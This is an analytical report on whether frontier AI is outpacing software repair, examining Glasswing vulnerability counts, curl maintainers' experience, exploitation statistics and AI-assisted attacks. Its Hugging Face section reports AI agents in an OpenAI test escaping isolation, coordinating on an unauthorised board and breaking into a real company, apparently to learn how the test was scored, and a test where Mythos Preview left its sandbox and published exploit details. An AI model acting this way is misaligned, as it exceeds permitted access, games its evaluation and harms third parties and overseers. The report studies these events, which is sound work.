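The most prominent warning came from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 group of large economies set up after the 2008 crisis to watch for risks that cross borders. At the end of August, its chair, Andrew Bailey of the Bank of England, warned in *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026) that the most advanced AI models may change the "speed, scale and economics of cyber risk" and so undermine confidence across markets. He called this "the most immediate concern from a financial stability perspective", according to CIR Magazine's *Bailey warns G20 over AI cyber risk to markets*.

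Bailey emphasized the fourth step of the IMF's argument. He told firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies" and to be able to restore their systems from "bare metal", meaning machines with no working software. He also warned that faster patching could create "resilience challenges" if firms can't adapt how they test changes and recover from failures, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* reports.

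In the published extracts, Bailey describes AI as a significant opportunity for defence and does not say that attackers are ahead. The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* reported that companies such as Microsoft were issuing more patches, but nobody had yet seen widespread exploitation of the newly disclosed flaws.

Stanciuc (2026), in *AI-driven cyber attacks are now the top risk to the financial system*, presented the FSB and the IMF as having independently reached the same ranking. This overstates their agreement, because the IMF is a member of the FSB and did not rank cyber risk above all others in its May post.

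The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report, October 2026* (2026) had separate chapters on hedge funds and on tokenization (recording assets as digital tokens), but it covered cyberattacks in its opening chapter as one of three main risks. In *IMF呼吁采取行动防范三大金融稳定风险*, 耿 and 刘 (2026) of the Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that the IMF also said these risks need not threaten financial stability by themselves but could do so if weaknesses in the system amplified them.

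In their summary of the October report, Vamvakidis and Wu wrote that AI "could accelerate both attacks and defenses" but did not say which side would gain more. They also gave a figure that was not in the May post. In more than 70% of reported cases in 2026, software providers had almost no time to patch a flaw before attackers exploited it, more than double the share in 2021.

That figure seems to support the IMF's original claim, but it counts only flaws that attackers used, and most flaws are never exploited. It also doesn't show how much of the change is due to AI, since comparing two dates five years apart can't separate the effect of models released in 2026 from a trend that began earlier. Where attackers strike before a patch exists, a bank can't protect itself by installing patches faster and has to rely on its other defences until the software provider releases a fix.

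## Records of flaws found and fixed since April 2026

If AI speeds up discovery more than repair, the number of unfixed flaws should grow. Public counts of flaws found and fixed since April 2026 allow a partial check. These counts cover open-source software much better than other software, and nearly all of them come from defenders, since attackers don't publish what they find.

### Ten thousand flaws in a month

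Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reported that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in the first month, an average of around 200 each. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times faster than before. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity, and its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

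Outsiders can't check the total because Anthropic didn't break it down by partner or say who rated the severity. Severity ratings tend to fall on review. In Anthropic's own scans of open-source software, reviewers examined 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 as real and 1,094 (62% of those examined) as that serious. If the model also rated the partners' 10,000, about 6,200 might keep their rating after the same review, but this estimate doesn't apply if the partners had already rated the flaws themselves.

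Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. This is one of the clearest public results, and because Mozilla fixed the flaws, the number doesn't depend on unproven reports. Epoch AI reports that Mozilla considered the model as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw.

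Epoch also counted the high- and critical-severity CVEs of 21 notable organisations. The count was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The rise coincides with the release of Mythos Preview, but Epoch didn't attribute all of it to a better model, because Glasswing's free credits and OpenAI's Daybreak programme also increased spending on finding flaws.

More spending alone could greatly increase the number of flaws found. For example, a hypothetical company spends $10,000 a month on AI searches and finds ten serious flaws. Free credits then let it run $36,000 worth of searches in a month with the same model. If it still finds flaws at the same rate per dollar, it finds 36, a 260% increase without any improvement in AI. In practice it would probably find fewer flaws per extra dollar, because the easy ones are found first, so spending may not explain the whole rise.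 Some of April's increase may also come from earlier work, since a flaw can take weeks to reach the public catalogue.

A fair test would give two models the same budget and the same code. Mozilla's comparison comes fairly close because it covers two models used on one product. But Anthropic didn't say how much searching went into each version of Firefox, and Mozilla presumably got better at using the tools in between.

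The spending explanation isn't clearly more reassuring about the risk the IMF describes. It would mean that older models, which anyone could already buy, can find many of these flaws for whoever pays for enough attempts, though criminals don't get $100 million in free credits.

### From candidate to patch

Within Glasswing, outsiders can follow flaws from discovery to repair only in Anthropic's scans of open-source projects. Anthropic publishes totals on a dashboard and lists individual findings in a ledger.

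A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that a Claude model reports. One of six outside security firms may then try to reproduce it, judge its severity and write a report for the maintainers. By 2 November the firms had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966 candidates and confirmed 94.2% of those reviewed (6,009) as valid, according to Anthropic. Anthropic had sent maintainers 1,862 reports after this review and 3,225 without it, and it warns that the unreviewed reports may contain false alarms. Maintainers had responded to 3,635 of the 5,087 reports and patched 629 of the flaws.

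| Date in 2026 | Candidates | Reported to maintainers | Patched, on the dashboard | Marked "fixed" in the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 | – |
| Early September | 26,153 | About 2,300 | 421 | 202 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 | 217 |

The September figures come from Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), and the number of reports is the sum of two of his ledger categories. Garrity also noticed that Anthropic's two counts of repairs disagreed. Anthropic's glossary defines the dashboard's term, "patched upstream", but not the ledger's term, "fixed". Details of a flaw appear in the ledger only when the disclosure period ends, which may be why so few are marked as fixed. The 97 patches in May belong in the same series as the 629 in November, and comparing them with the ledger's 217 would make repair look much slower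 than it was.

The choice of denominator matters even more. The 217 fixes are 0.6% of all candidates, and the 629 patches are 1.7% of candidates but 12% of reports. Reports are the better denominator for judging how fast maintainers work, because maintainers can't fix flaws they haven't heard about. By that measure, the fixed share rose from 6% in May to 12% in November, even though many of the November reports were only weeks old.

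But the backlog of unpatched reports also grew. Maintainers patched a little over 20 of these flaws a week between May and September and about 25 a week after that, while Anthropic's reports rose by more than 300 a week in the autumn. At 25 a week, clearing the 4,458 unpatched reports would take more than three years, even if no more arrived. This estimate is too pessimistic in one respect, because many of the reports will not need a security patch.

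Some of the delay comes before maintainers learn of a flaw. About 4,100 confirmed findings had not gone to maintainers as checked reports by November. An unknown number of these are duplicates or flaws already reported, but Anthropic acknowledges that it and its partners have confirmed many real bugs they lack the capacity to report. More than 31,000 candidate findings had not had an outside review.

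In May, Anthropic wrote that a high- or critical-severity bug took two weeks to patch on average. Maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 such bugs that Anthropic had reported by then. If the average covers only finished repairs, it leaves out the slow ones. For example, if the first 75 took 14 days and the other 455 end up taking 90, the average for all 530 would be 79 days.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were still well inside the 90-day period before publication, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and its reports were adding to "an already-overloaded security ecosystem". By November, the 90-day period had passed for everything reported in May, so the first reason explains much less than it did.

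### VulnCheck's criticism

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harshly critical of Glasswing. Its author, Patrick Garrity, had tracked 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, roughly 0.5% of the 93,450 published in 2026 up to 9 November. He knew of two that attackers had exploited. He called the 217 fixes "a staggering failure".

VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities and their exploitation, so it gains if customers believe they need help telling the important flaws from the rest. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) points this out in a German comparison of VulnCheck's figures with Anthropic's. He runs an AI vulnerability search of his own, so he isn't neutral either. Both men worked from public numbers, though, so readers can check most of what they say.

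Garrity copied the figures correctly but misread several of them:

- He calls the 37,966 candidates "reported findings". Anthropic had reported 5,087.
- He counts 15 new fixes between September and November. On the dashboard, the number of patches rose by 208.
- He describes 7,349 findings as "made public". Most of those ledger entries are only a hash, a date and perhaps a severity rating, so the public can't tell what the flaw is.
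- He takes the jump in duplicates, from 2 to more than 1,650, as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. In the ledger, Anthropic uses "duplicate" for a bug that matches another of its own findings. It files a flaw that was already known to others under "withdrawn", a category with 419 entries.

The 0.5% is also less informative than it looks, because it compares seven months of Glasswing with more than ten months of all published CVEs. If publication was steady through the year, the share since April is closer to 0.7%. More importantly, the figure leaves out most of what the partners found. Cornelißen notes that flaws Microsoft or Cisco find in their own products and quietly patch never reach Anthropic's ledger. Mozilla's 271 fixes in one version of Firefox outnumber the 217 that Garrity counts for the whole project. But the partners may not have made many repairs that outsiders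 can't see, and neither Anthropic's supporters nor its critics can use such repairs as evidence.

It's hard to tell from the two exploited flaws whether Glasswing works. One was in Ghost, a program for running websites, and let a stranger read a site's database without logging in. The number would be low even if the project had no effect, because attackers never use most vulnerabilities, whoever finds them. It would also be low if the project worked, because maintainers would fix flaws before attackers learned of them.

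Other parts of the criticism hold up better. In September, Garrity found that among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Anthropic reports the most serious-looking findings first, so a high share from Claude is expected, but the maintainers were rating the same flaws. Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, so some findings waited in the queue until they were no longer useful.

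His complaint about the 94.2% rate of valid findings is partly right. The rate covers only the 17% of candidates that outside firms had reviewed, and a real bug counts as valid even if it is already known or the maintainer won't fix it. Anthropic discloses both facts, but a reader who sees "94.2% true positives" beside the word "vulnerabilities" will probably assume that maintainers agree with 94% of the reports. The maintainers of at least one well-documented project disagreed with most of the reports they received.

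### What curl's maintainers received

That project is curl, the heavily checked data transfer program in which Mythos Preview had found one minor vulnerability in the spring. The same scan also described about twenty ordinary bugs, with hardly any false alarms. Earlier AI tools had led to more fixes, though they had easier bugs to find. Daniel Stenberg, who founded and leads the project, concluded in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that the hype about the model was "primarily marketing".

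*AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) reports that by 24 August, neither Mythos nor OpenAI's Codex Security was finding anything new in curl. Fort's company, AISLE, then ran its own AI system on the code and sent in 29 reports, six of which became CVEs. This is a vendor's account of its own success, but Stenberg's *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026) also credits AISLE with 35 published curl vulnerabilities over about a year, more than any other group or person has ever found.

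Then Anthropic reported a flaw that the curl project rated "high", its first at that level since 2023. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the maintainers brought their next release forward by a few weeks, to 14 October, and also fixed 21 less serious vulnerabilities in it. So finding nothing in August didn't mean that the code had no flaws. Anthropic may have used a newer model or searched for longer. Either way, a scan that finds nothing gives a defender limited reassurance, because an attacker can try again later.

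The early release also shows that an overworked project can move quickly when a flaw is serious enough. Minor flaws are a problem because there are so many of them. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg describes key maintainers as strained and overloaded, and writes that the project aims "to not drown". Since 26 October, it has required people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone can help to assess and fix them, while more serious ones stay private. Over 90% of submissions in recent years had been below the "high" level, so most reports now skip the secrecy that coordinated disclosure normally provides. Attackers can read about these flaws before a patch exists, which adds exposure before the patch's release, the point from which the formula D − E measures. The added risk is small for trivial flaws, as long as the first severity rating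 is right.

Accurate AI-assisted reports are now a bigger problem for maintainers than bad ones. According to *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026), invented vulnerabilities had practically disappeared since the spring. Within a few months curl had received hundreds of reports, all involving AI in some way, and most were accurate but far too long. Many included a good proof of concept, which used to be one of the hardest parts of reporting a flaw. Accurate reports take longer to handle than false ones, which a maintainer can reject in minutes, because someone has to read and assess each one and usually fix the flaw.

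After Anthropic found the serious flaw, Stenberg thought it could be useful to join its OSS Scanner, a service launched in October that scans open-source projects on request and leaves the maintainers to check the results. On 5 November the project received an email announcing 45 security vulnerabilities, along with 23 ordinary bugs. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdict on the 45:

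- 5 were vulnerabilities, all of low severity.
- 36 were ordinary bugs.
- 3 were not bugs.
- 1 was completely wrong, and its suggested change would have created the very vulnerability it warned about.

This replaces the earlier count that VulnCheck used, in which 19 of the first 34 were rejected. The final result is worse for Anthropic's labels, since 40 of the 45 were not vulnerabilities. But 41 of them (91%) described a real problem, which is close to the 94.2% on Anthropic's dashboard. Both counts can be right because a mistake in the code isn't always a security flaw. Stenberg thought the reports were high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. He added that curl had recently raised its bar for what counts as a low-severity flaw, so the same reports would have scored somewhat better a year earlier.

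By 18 November, the maintainers had dealt with 30 of the 41 problems in under two weeks, though no user had ever run into the problems. Some of Anthropic's suggested patches were almost exactly what the project needed. More often, someone had to work through the long report and write the fix. In his weekly email of 14 November, Stenberg counted more than 50 public reports since the change of policy and said it was a challenge to find time to develop curl at all. If the findings stay this trivial, he may reconsider taking part.

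### When someone checks the reports first

By May, several other maintainers had already told Anthropic that they were severely short of time, and some had asked it to slow down its reports. Anthropic still pays firms to check findings, but it now also sends unchecked ones to maintainers who ask for everything. It had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked findings by early October, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). The dashboard for 2 November shows only 3,225. Anthropic attributes the drop to duplicates and withdrawn findings, so some maintainers must have received reports of the same bug more than once.

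GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, and its owner Microsoft ran a pilot called Codename MDASH that cut thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects, according to Wolf and Cochran's *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (2026). A Microsoft model scanned the code, GitHub's security team removed duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers confirmed each remaining problem by hand and worked out a fix. The manual checks took an average of about two days per project, according to 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026).

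By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, or 56%, compared with 12% of Anthropic's reports. The sample is small, and all six projects had received money from a GitHub security fund, so their maintainers may have had more time than most. But Cornelißen reports a similar result from his own search, which checks every finding and attaches evidence before a maintainer sees it. Maintainers had fixed 80% of its 120 findings in 15 projects. His search averaged eight findings per project, and Anthropic's 5,087 reports across 680 projects averaged about seven and a half, so the number of reports per project does not explain the difference in fix rates. The difference may come from the checking, the age of the reports or the choice of projects.

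Even in the pilot, only 14 of the 55 fixes had reached users in a release. The other 41 protected almost nobody yet, and attackers could study the changed code if it was already public.

A maintainer of ImageMagick, an image-processing program in the pilot, said that reading and understanding a security report normally took 30 minutes to an hour, before any work on a fix. At that rate, curl's 45 reports would take 23 to 45 hours to read, and Anthropic's 5,087 would take 2,500 to 5,100. A maintainer of Netty, another of the pilot's six projects, said that finding flaws was no longer the bottleneck and that fixing them depended on maintainers' limited time. Many maintainers are volunteers. For open-source software, these accounts are good evidence for the IMF's premise that repair depends on people. The pilot suggests that some of this work, though it still needs people, can move from volunteers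 to paid staff.

### Large vendors and banks

Companies that fix their own code seem to patch faster than open-source projects. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, an Anthropic tool for businesses, customers used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, about 700 a week. Anthropic says they were faster largely because they didn't have to go through volunteers and coordinated disclosure. It didn't say how serious the flaws were, so the comparison with 20 or 25 open-source patches a week is rough.

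Large software vendors have also released far more patches than usual. By May, one Palo Alto Networks release had contained over five times the normal number, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Poireault (2026) reports in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* that Microsoft broke its own record in three consecutive monthly releases.

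These numbers show that vendors can produce a lot of patches, but not whether they are keeping up with the flaws they find. A vendor that announces a record 500 fixes in a month is catching up if it found 400 flaws that month, but falling far behind if it found 2,000. Outsiders would need to know how many flaws each vendor has found and how long it took to patch each one. The large vendors in Glasswing have not published a ledger like Anthropic's.

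The open-source results may not carry over to finance. If the security writer Bruce Schneier is right that models are weakest on unfamiliar software such as regional banking systems, AI will find fewer flaws there for both attackers and defenders, and the number of flaws found in Firefox or curl is a poor guide to how many.

Each record release from Microsoft gives banks more fixes to test before they install them. The best recent figures on installation come from the credit rating company Moody's, which found that organisations took a median of 87 days to patch vulnerabilities that attackers were known to have used, and 107 days for the rest, Poireault reports. The slow bank in the earlier example of the exposure formula took 30 days. If attackers can build an exploit within a day of a patch's release, an organisation at the 87-day median is exposed for almost three months.

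In 2025, 60% of the organisations that Moody's studied had at least one known exploited flaw that was visible from the internet. In any given month, nearly 40% had one that was more than 45 days old, according to SecureWorld's *Corporate Perimeter Hygiene Lags Behind AI Threats, Report Shows*. SecureWorld's *The Vulnerability Velocity* reports that organisations with more than 10,000 employees had significantly more of these flaws because they run more systems.

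None of these figures is specific to banks. Big banks' size and old systems suggest that they patch slowly, but they are also supervised more closely than most companies and spend heavily on security, which suggests that they patch quickly. Sivesind (2026), in *The AI Vulnerability Arms Race*, describes a separate Moody's report on banks and the new models. In that report's title, Moody's predicts that "deep defenses" will help banks. This is a judgment about how well banks can withstand attacks, not a measurement of how fast they patch.

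The Moody's patching times also predate Mythos Preview. They come from February 2026 data on flaws disclosed over the previous two years. Moody's warned that attackers may have become faster since then and that patching times may have changed.

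## Records of real attacks

If AI has made exploits faster and cheaper for criminals, they should be attacking more flaws, and sooner after disclosure. The IMF's May post gave no attack data, but in the June Note, Adrian and colleagues chart the average time attackers took to exploit a flaw after its disclosure, and the share of exploited flaws they used on or before the day of disclosure. From 2018 to 2026, the time fell sharply and the share rose.

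The numbers come from Zero Day Clock, a website created by Sergej Epp, security chief at the software company Sysdig. It tracks **time to exploit**, which runs from a vulnerability's public disclosure to its first confirmed use in a real attack. The median was 771 days in 2018 and 84 days in 2021, according to Resilient Cyber. StackHawk (2026), a security vendor, reports that it was close to zero by 2023.

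Most of this fall came years before Mythos Preview, so the chart can't show what that model changed. The median would be a poor guide even now. According to an early description of its method, Zero Day Clock counts negative times as zero when it computes medians, so a median of zero can't fall further, however fast attackers become. The June Note uses an average that excludes the most extreme values. That average can go below zero, and StackHawk reports that it has.

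### What distorts time to exploit

The most detailed criticism is jericho.blog's *Zero Day Clock* (2026). The blogger works on VulnDB, a commercial vulnerability database that competes with the free sources the Clock uses, but likes the idea of the project and gives specific objections.

The website had two definitions of when the measured period ended. On one page, it ended at the first confirmed attack, and on another, it ended when a confirmed exploit became available, which can happen months before anyone uses it in an attack.

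The starting date is also a problem, because the Clock's early method used the day a flaw entered the US government's vulnerability database, which can be later than the real disclosure. Suppose a supplier announces a flaw and releases a patch on Monday, attackers strike on Wednesday, and the database lists the flaw on Friday. The time to exploit is then minus two days and the flaw counts as a zero-day, although anyone who installed the patch on Monday was safe. Errors like this may help explain why the Clock showed 320 zero-days for 2024 when VulnDB had 89. Google counted 78 that year, according to Paganini (2026), in *Google GTIG*.

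Old records have the opposite problem of making exploitation look slower than it was, because hardly anyone kept lists of exploited flaws in 2018. If attackers used a flaw that spring but it first appeared on a list in 2022, the recorded time is four years instead of a few weeks.

Exploitation in recent years looks faster than it is because the slower attacks haven't happened yet. In an invented example, 100 flaws become public every 1 January, and every year attackers exploit 40 of them the same day, 30 after 100 days and 30 after 1,000 days. For the flaws of 2018, the average time to exploit is 330 days and the zero-day share is 40%. By 1 June 2026, only 70 of that year's flaws have been exploited, so the average is 43 days and the zero-day share is 57%. Both numbers have moved as they do in the IMF's chart, even though the attackers' behaviour hasn't changed.

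VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) lists 495 flaws that the company first recorded as exploited between January and June. Attackers had used 116 of them, or 23%, on or before the day the flaw's CVE was published. But many of the 495 were old flaws, and among the 191 that attackers used within 31 days of publication, the share is 61%. Such differences in which flaws are counted may partly explain how the IMF could report in October that software providers had almost no time to patch in over 70% of cases.

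Every version of the measure also leaves out undetected attacks and flaws that nobody exploited. A time to exploit near zero therefore applies only to the small minority of flaws that attackers use.

The fall is probably at least partly real, though. *Project Glasswing and Vulnerability Exploitation Velocity* (Williams, 2026) cites a separate measurement by the security company Rapid7. The median time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on the US government's list of exploited flaws fell from 8.5 to 5 days in one year. Rapid7 published that figure by mid-April, too early for Mythos Preview to have affected it.

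### Did exploitation rise in 2026?

The number of newly exploited flaws rose, but much less than the number of known flaws. VulnCheck counted 495 newly exploited flaws, 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of published CVEs grew by 45%. Newly exploited flaws equaled 1.4% of new CVEs, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023.

VulnCheck's counts by age give a better idea of what changed. The table compares the first half of 2026 with half of the 2025 total.

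| Age of the flaw at the first evidence of exploitation | 2025, average per half-year | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited on or before the day of publication | 128 | 116 |
| 1 to 31 days | 40 | 75 |
| 32 to 365 days | 114 | 156 |
| 1 to 2 years | 46 | 56 |
| Over 2 years | 114 | 92 |
| Total | 442 | 495 |

The number of flaws attackers exploited in the month after publication almost doubled, while the number they exploited before publication did not rise. The median age of exploited flaws fell from 120 days to 80. Faster exploit building would produce roughly this pattern, since AI that turns patches into exploits should mostly increase attacks on flaws that are already public.

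Closer monitoring of WordPress plugins could also explain an increase in recorded fast attacks. A third of the 495 flaws were in programs for running websites, many of them in WordPress plugins, and Patchstack, a WordPress security company, was the first to report 70 of them. Garrity, who wrote the report, concluded from a separate analysis that early exploitation was holding steady. He grouped flaws by CVE publication date and found that attackers had used roughly 200 from the first half of 2026 within 31 days of publication, compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024. He considered AI's impact so far "real but modest" and the publicity overdone.

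Google's figures show a larger rise. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that Google recorded 141 exploited vulnerabilities from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly rate therefore rose by two-thirds, from 10.6 to 17.6. Zero-days rose from 8 to 11 a month, so known flaws rose from about 2.6 to 6.6. As in VulnCheck's data, known flaws account for more than half of the increase. Google's researchers thought it "possible" that attackers now find it easier to have AI study patches than to look for new flaws.

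However, zero-days also increased. Google defines a zero-day as a flaw that attackers exploited before a patch was publicly available. At 11 a month, there would be 132 in 2026, compared with the 100 Google counted in 2023 and the 90 in 2025. Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that its counts may change as researchers discover past incidents.

These totals vary widely by source. For the first half of 2026, Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* lists 239 exploited flaws, VulnCheck lists 495, and the US government lists 82. Changes within one list over time are more informative than comparisons between lists.

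This evidence does not show that the rise began in April. VulnCheck's half-year and Google's eight months both include time before and after Mythos Preview was announced. Rapid7 (2026) reported that "newly exploited vulnerabilities" jumped from 8% to 40% in the second quarter, which fits the timing better. But a percentage can rise because attackers used fewer old flaws, and one quarter is a short period.

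Even a clear jump after April would not be direct evidence about Mythos Preview, because criminals had no general access to it. They could have used other models or benefited from defenders' work, since vulnerability disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August and many came with a patch to study.

In February, before Mythos Preview, an AI agent from the company Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within seven days. But VulnCheck found that attackers had used only 14 (1.3%) of the 1,061 vulnerabilities it traced to AI-assisted discovery, about the same rate as for all flaws.

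Companies that investigate break-ins saw fast attacks but little use of AI. *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026) reports that attackers exploited high-severity flaws within three days on average in the third quarter, and that AI appeared in 8% of the incidents Rapid7 tracked. About 71% of exploitation began within a week of disclosure, according to *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026). Rapid7 concluded that attackers were adopting AI agents more slowly than the technology allowed.

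The true share of these attacks that used AI is probably higher than 8%, because an exploit that a model wrote can look the same to the victim as one that a person wrote, unless the attacker leaves the tools behind. But even if the share were three times as high, about three-quarters of these attacks would still have involved no AI.

### Exploits that attackers built with AI

The evidence for AI's role is better when investigators recover the attacker's own files. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a script from the criminals who planned to use an unknown flaw in a system administration tool on a large scale. The script was full of tutorial-style explanations, had the tidy format typical of AI-written code, and included a severity score that the model had made up. Google had "high confidence" that AI had helped find and exploit the flaw, and called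 this the first zero-day exploit it believed attackers had developed with AI.

These clues are convincing evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked for the code. Google also argues that language models are good at spotting this kind of flaw. The developer had wrongly built in an exception to the second login check. Older automated tools tend to miss such exceptions because nothing crashes when someone uses one.

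The zero-day exploit was also limited, because it bypassed only the second login check and the attacker still needed a valid username and password. Google warned the software's maker and may have stopped the attack before it began.

In September, Google said it had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets, but two months later it had. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) describes a tool called exploit_agent, which Google found on a server its operator had left exposed. Whenever a patch came out for a popular web program, the tool looked for the flaw it fixed, wrote an exploit and ran it without human approval. Its configuration file contained a comment in Russian, and most of the victims seem to have been French websites in media, entertainment and education.

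The server also held data stolen from victims, so the operator had broken into real systems. But it held password-guessing scripts too, so it isn't clear how much of the data was stolen using the AI-built exploits. Tools like this one give up stealth for speed and leave many traces, according to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026). A bank with a good security team might notice them sooner than a small website would.

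The clearest case of harm involved PaperCut, a program that manages printers. On 27 August, its maker released emergency patches for two flaws that attackers were already exploiting. There is no public evidence that AI played a part in those first attacks, but its role in a second campaign, which began four days later, is well documented.

The security company GreyNoise reconstructed that campaign almost minute by minute. The attacker used OpenAI's coding agent Codex with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. On 31 August the attacker set up a workspace and downloaded the advisory, and 34 minutes later had a first list of possible victims. After testing the attack in a private lab, the attacker sent out hundreds of AI agents. They broke into at least 440 PaperCut systems in 48 countries, 204 of them in education, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI-Orchestrated PaperCut Attack Compromises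 440 Servers Across 48 Countries*. In at least 12 cases the attacker got administrator control of the victim's whole network, SC Media reports.

This is close to what the IMF described, with one widely used program, a fresh patch and hundreds of victims within days. In terms of the exposure formula D − E, the attacker needed a little over four days, most of which passed before the work began. An organisation that installed the patch within three days was safe from this attacker, though perhaps not from the earlier ones. Moody's figures suggest that most organisations take much longer.

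Blackpoint Cyber, a second company that investigated PaperCut attacks, saw nothing new in the technique. Its report, *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, describes saving human effort as the main effect of AI. The recovered tools could work on 200 targets at once and retry failed ones up to 100 times, which would have been tedious for a person. This supports the June Note's emphasis on scale and shows that an attacker did not need a restricted model to reach that scale.

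### Hugging Face, Anthropic and Binance

In July, AI agents in an OpenAI cyber security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The evaluator METR (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how OpenAI scored the test.

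This is strong evidence that models can break into a real company with real defences, not only into simulated networks. It is little help in estimating what such an attack would cost a criminal, since OpenAI supplied the models and the computers. It also suggests that break-ins can happen without a human attacker planning them, a danger the May post did not discuss. In the June Note, Adrian and colleagues describe a milder example, a controlled test in which Mythos Preview escaped its sandbox, reached the internet and published details of an exploit on public websites without instructions to do so.

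The second event was an intrusion into Anthropic's business systems. Researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, said their AI agents got in through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion, which exposed some customers' contact and account details but no model weights (the files that make up a trained model), source code or conversations. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its reward programme for reporting flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

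Whichever of them is right about the severity, the case supports the IMF's concern about shared suppliers. Anthropic had used Mythos Preview for longer than anyone else, but that did not prevent a break-in through another company's software. Most banks also run a lot of software they didn't write and can't inspect. But Cathedral's staff are security professionals, so the case isn't evidence that beginners could do the same.

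In the third and by far the most expensive event, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October. The FBI blamed North Korea. After investigating, Binance described months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of its own AI tools. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that the other steps needed no AI, and that the attack was new because the victim had AI, not because the attacker did.

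If Segal is right, we can learn almost nothing about the price of exploits from the year's largest known theft. Attackers who can spend months on one victim and expect billions in return could already afford an exploit costing a few thousand dollars. The theft is better evidence that a company's own AI systems can give attackers another way in, a risk the June Note mentions only briefly.

### Break-ins that need no exploit

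The June Note's other attack statistic is breakout time, which is how long attackers take to move beyond the first machine they compromise. CrowdStrike's average was 29 minutes. Adrian and colleagues call this a 65% reduction in a year, but CrowdStrike's average for 2024 was 48 minutes, so the time fell by about 40%, which is a 65% increase in speed.

Either way, defenders have less time to react. But breakout time is measured from when the attacker gets in, so the figure doesn't show whether getting in has become cheaper or easier. The figure also predates Mythos Preview. CrowdStrike reported that activity by attackers who use AI rose 89% from 2024 to 2025, but this doesn't show how much of the increase in speed was due to AI.

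A footnote to the same passage weakens the IMF's argument more than is clear from the main text. According to the footnote, the vast majority of detected attacks used no malware, and the intruders moved through "authorized pathways and trusted systems", often as an employee would. Someone who logs in with a stolen password doesn't need to exploit a software flaw, and a patch won't keep them out.

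The effect of cheaper exploits on the total number of break-ins therefore depends on how many break-ins start with an exploit. If 20 out of 100 do, and cheaper exploits double that number, the total rises to 120. If 60 do, it rises to 160. The footnote doesn't show whether 20 or 60 is closer, because an attacker can get in with an exploit and then use only legitimate tools. The attackers may also be changing their methods. The victims of the PaperCut attacks had a flaw in their software, so strong passwords alone would not have protected them.

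### No systemic attack on finance so far

By early December 2026, no publicly known cyberattack had caused the kind of crisis the IMF warned about, in which many banks stop operating at once and payments halt. The Binance theft was very large, but it hit only one exchange. The PaperCut campaign hit hundreds of organisations at once, but it attacked them through printer software, and nearly half of the affected systems were in education.

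The lack of a systemic attack in the eight months since April is some evidence against the most alarming predictions. If the chance of such an attack had been 30% each month, the chance of seeing none in that time would have been about 6%.

Eight months without a systemic attack is very weak evidence against the IMF's warning, which was about a rare event becoming less rare. If the yearly chance of such an attack used to be 10% and AI has tripled it to 30%, eight months without one would be likely in both cases, with a probability of 93% at the old risk and 79% at the new one.

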